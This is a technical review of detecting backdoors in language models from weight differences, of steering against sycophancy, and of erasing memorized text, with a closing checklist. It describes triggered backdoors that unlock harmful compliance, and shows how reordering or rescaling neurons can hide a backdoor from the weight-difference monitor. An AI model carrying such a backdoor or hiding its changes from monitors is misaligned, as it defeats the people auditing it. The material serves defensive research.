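To train a probe, a developer needs examples of the unwanted behavior. These are hard to get for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, therefore look for backdoors in the weights. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the attention output matrix and the feedforward layer's outgoing weights) and subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one. They then split the difference into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition:

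ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the vectors v, and the singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest. For a hidden activation a, fine-tuning adds σ₁ (v₁ · a) u₁ + σ₂ (v₂ · a) u₂ + … to the matrix's output to the residual stream. The first few vectors u are therefore the directions in which fine-tuning changed the output most.

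These directions do not depend on how the change is spread over the entries of the matrix. Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to every entry of a 2 × 2 matrix. No entry stands out, but the change has a single nonzero singular value, 4, with u = v = (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate the input and output axes by 45 degrees, the same change has one entry of 4 and three zeros. The ranking of entries is now different, but the singular value is still 4 and u is the same direction, written as (1, 0) in the new coordinates. In general, rotations Q and R turn each piece σ u vᵀ into σ (Qu)(Rv)ᵀ, so the singular vectors are equivariant under rotations. But stretching an axis can change them, because it doesn't preserve lengths and right angles.

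Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 vectors u from each matrix. For each vector, they record the range of its cosine similarities with the model's activations on ordinary conversations, then flag any prompt whose similarity falls outside that range. This limits false alarms because, among n ordinary prompts, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given vector and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t vectors, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 vectors and 100,000 prompts.

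Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For three of five backdoors trained with LoRA, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt before the model began its reply. It flagged 97% for the fourth backdoor but only 27% for the fifth, or 67% when the reply was also monitored. They attribute the low rate to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. With rarer triggers, the monitor flagged 53% before the reply and 70% when the reply was included. False alarms stayed below 1% on ordinary conversations and on MMLU questions.

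The method also outperformed two alternatives on five models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback. It caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. At a 2% false-alarm rate, flagging prompts by the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, depending on the model. BEAT, a detector that uses only outputs, caught at most 32%. The size of the activation difference is a poor signal because ordinary safety training changes activations too.

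### When relabeling hides a weight change

Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if both models use the same gauge. Suppose two neurons in the base model have outgoing weights (1, 5), and fine-tuning changes them to (1, 5.1). The difference is (0, 0.1). If someone then swaps the two neurons in the fine-tuned model, its weights become (5.1, 1) and the difference becomes (4.1, −4), which hides the real change. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness but point out that an unusually large weight difference would reveal the shuffling.

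Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested the problem on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a backdoor that makes it mention whales. They compared three ways of detecting what fine-tuning had changed:

- They took the leading singular vectors of the weight change and estimated which words each direction would make the model more likely to produce.
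- They did the same with the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text.
- They compared the models' outputs on ordinary text and listed the words whose scores fine-tuning had raised most often.

The table shows the best rank of any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

| Method | Original backdoor | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text |
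|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of the weight change | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Average activation difference | 2 | 2 | 368 |
| Output comparison | 1 | 1 | 8,582 |

Relabeling, which included the hidden units that feed the attention output matrices, affected only the weight method, because the model still computed the same function. The other two methods failed when the backdoor left no trace on ordinary text. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) had suggested that weight and activation methods were unlikely to miss the same cases, which this experiment supports. Matching the two models' neurons by their activations before subtracting, as Sweeney does, should undo the relabeling, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

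Comparing outputs worked as well as any more elaborate method on the original backdoor, so describing the model's internals is worth the extra effort mainly in harder cases.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the whale backdoor, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusal, however, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weight method detected that fine-tuning had changed refusal in both models, but not that a trigger controlled it in the backdoored one. Using the rankings also requires knowing which words to look for, which a real auditor would not know.

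### Steering character traits

Much recent work on steering uses persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure turns a description of the trait into two groups of responses and computes a difference-of-means vector from them. Subtracting this vector while the model runs should suppress the trait.

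In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of steering direction matters. They gave two models philosophical questions along with the user's opinion, and measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that matched it. They built one steering vector from about 2,000 examples of sycophantic and honest answers. They took others from an existing library of roles, including "skeptic" and "judge", that was built without data about sycophancy. Vectors for the three critical roles had on average 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B, although none pointed in nearly the same direction as that vector (all absolute cosines were below 0.17).

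Random vectors of the same length served as a control. In Gemma, they barely changed the preference for the user's answer, and every critical role had an effect at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the random vectors' average. In Qwen, the random vectors also made the model less sycophantic, with between a third and a half of the role vectors' effect, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect in Qwen may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

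A less sycophantic model does not necessarily give better advice. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model pushed back in 16% of the cases where it should have. Steering against the sycophancy vector raised this to only 20%, while steering with a direction derived from the replies of models trained to give better advice raised it to 39%. The second method also increased unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%.

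Steering can also unintentionally change safety behavior. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a method that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. This is meant to reduce the training pressure to build the trait into the weights. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), and compared no steering with steering at the highest strength they tried. The table shows how often the models trained on the hallucination data complied with harmful requests on the HarmBench test, and how strongly they still hallucinated.

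| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector affected refusal much more than the trait it was named after. This side effect was welcome, though the vector may mostly have kept the fine-tuning data from weakening refusal. With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and varied between tests. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance did not change on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on a second test and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues did not include a random vector for comparison, so it is unclear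 how much of the change in refusal depended on the vector's direction.

Researchers can't easily predict such side effects from the vectors themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites findings that the similarity between steering vectors is a poor predictor of the outcome, and that making two vectors perpendicular doesn't stop them from interfering with each other. Many behaviors also resist steering at every layer and strength, according to earlier work cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025).

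The simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the desired behavior in the prompt. Neither Kelkar and colleagues' main comparison nor Tang and colleagues' study includes this baseline, so neither shows that steering has an advantage over prompting. Comparisons with fine-tuning are also incomplete. Tang and colleagues reduced both traits to below 6% by steering while the model ran, but they steered the original models, whose scores started at 4–34%, whereas the fine-tuned models started at 89–100%. A broader evaluation, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), found that no activation steering method beat its baseline on the target behavior without causing more side effects overall.

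### Removing memorized text

Directions in weight space have been more useful for removing behaviors. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from reciting its training data without specifying which passages to suppress. They used curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

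A memorized passage is usually sensitive to small changes in a few directions, but these directions differ between passages. Suppose each of 100 passages has a curvature of 10 in its own direction and none in the others' directions. The average curvature in each direction is then only 0.1. A mechanism that all the passages use, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average curvature of 1. Deleting directions with low average curvature should therefore remove memorized text and keep shared abilities.

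Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature with K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher matrix introduced earlier. For a weight matrix W, let A be the average of aaᵀ, where a is the incoming activation vector, and let G be the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the estimated curvature of the loss when W changes along uvᵀ is λμ.

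The method writes W as a sum of such pieces and keeps them in order of decreasing curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has 9 and 1, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The first piece accounts for 72% of the total, so if the chosen share is 60%, the method keeps that piece and deletes the other three.

In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, they edited two feedforward matrices in each of three layers this way. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to zero from examples of memorized text, and with deleting each matrix's smallest singular components. The table shows how often the models still recited a passage exactly. BalancedSubnet was trained on other passages from the same collection, but not on the historical quotations. Perplexity measures how poorly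 the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Passages from training data | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet (individual weights) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Loss curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular components of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The large gap on quotations favors directions over individual weights. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinates, because BalancedSubnet learned from a particular set of passages while the other two methods looked for general structure. A fairer test would also use average curvature to choose individual weights.

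Curvature also had little advantage over ordinary singular components, which need no data about activations or gradients. The advantage was larger in a 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-component edit. Curvature also did better in an image classifier that had memorized random labels for a tenth of its training images. Both edits cut the classifier's use of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and only to 67.8% with the singular-component edit.

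The edit to the 7-billion-parameter model also damaged other abilities, so low-curvature directions evidently contain more than memorized passages. The model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions that required remembered facts and 66–74% on mathematics. In one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

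To preserve other abilities, *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts new learning or unlearning to low-curvature directions. This is safe only for abilities represented in the data used to measure the curvature.

### Which symmetries the curvature edit respects

Merullo and colleagues do not test their method on rewritten models, but its formulas imply that it makes the same edit after the coordinates are reordered or rotated. The eigenvectors change with the coordinates, and the eigenvalues stay the same. A mask over individual weights still works after reordering but not after rotation, because rotation spreads each weight over many entries.

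Rescaling a model can change which weights a curvature-based edit deletes, even if the rescaling leaves the model's function unchanged. In this model's gated feedforward layers, we can do this by multiplying a hidden unit's plain weighted sum by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Suppose two such units each have one incoming weight, the input has a mean square of 1, and the gradients at the units are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 4 and 1. The curvatures are then 4 and 1, so a method that retains 60% of the total curvature keeps the first weight and deletes the second. If we rescale the first unit, its gradient becomes ten times smaller and its curvature drops to 0.04, so the method keeps the second weight and deletes the first.

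K-FAC gives the same curvature for the same functional change in both gauges. The ranking differs because it compares weight changes of equal length, and length depends on the gauge. In this example, multiplying each curvature by the square of the weight would make the ranking the same in both gauges, because the first weight grows tenfold as its curvature falls a hundredfold.

### Checks before relying on a location

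These cases suggest five checks on a claim that some part of a model is the right place to intervene:

- Rewrite the model without changing its function, including by rescaling where the architecture allows it, and repeat the whole procedure. If the translated results disagree, the claim depends on the gauge.
- Apply an equally large intervention at a random location. If it works as well, the chosen location does not explain the effect.
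- Use prompts that played no part in finding the location or setting the strength. This rules out an intervention that works only on the examples used to build it.
- Test other abilities and several kinds of safety behavior. An intervention can appear to succeed by damaging the model or by changing something that the unwanted behavior shares with others.
- After a removal, run a relearning test, as *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) does with paragraphs that leave out direct answers to the test questions. This rules out an edit that only hid the knowledge.

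The next table applies these checks to the main interventions above.

| Intervention | Relabeling | Random location | New prompts | Other abilities | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the weight change | Failed | Not tested | Passed for most backdoors | Few false alarms | Does not apply |
| Steering sycophancy with role vectors | Not tested directly | Passed in Gemma, unclear in Qwen | Passed on similar questions | 16 factual claims only | Does not apply |
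| Steering during fine-tuning | Not tested | Not tested | Traits only partly reduced | Refusal changed | Not tested |
| Removal by loss curvature | Rescaling can change the edit | Not tested | Passed on quotations | Arithmetic and facts suffered | Not tested |

The failure in the first row comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues, who used the same singular vectors to audit a model rather than monitor its conversations. Sweeney's sycophancy vectors for TinyLlama did pass a relabeling test after being translated, so role vectors in the residual stream probably would too. In Kelkar and colleagues' work, 12% to 15% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to set the steering strength for another run.

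Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text to resurface after further training and do not claim to have removed it completely. The best relearning results come from selective gradient masking and *LACUNA*, which control where knowledge is stored during training. Neither compares the chosen weights with the same number of other weights.
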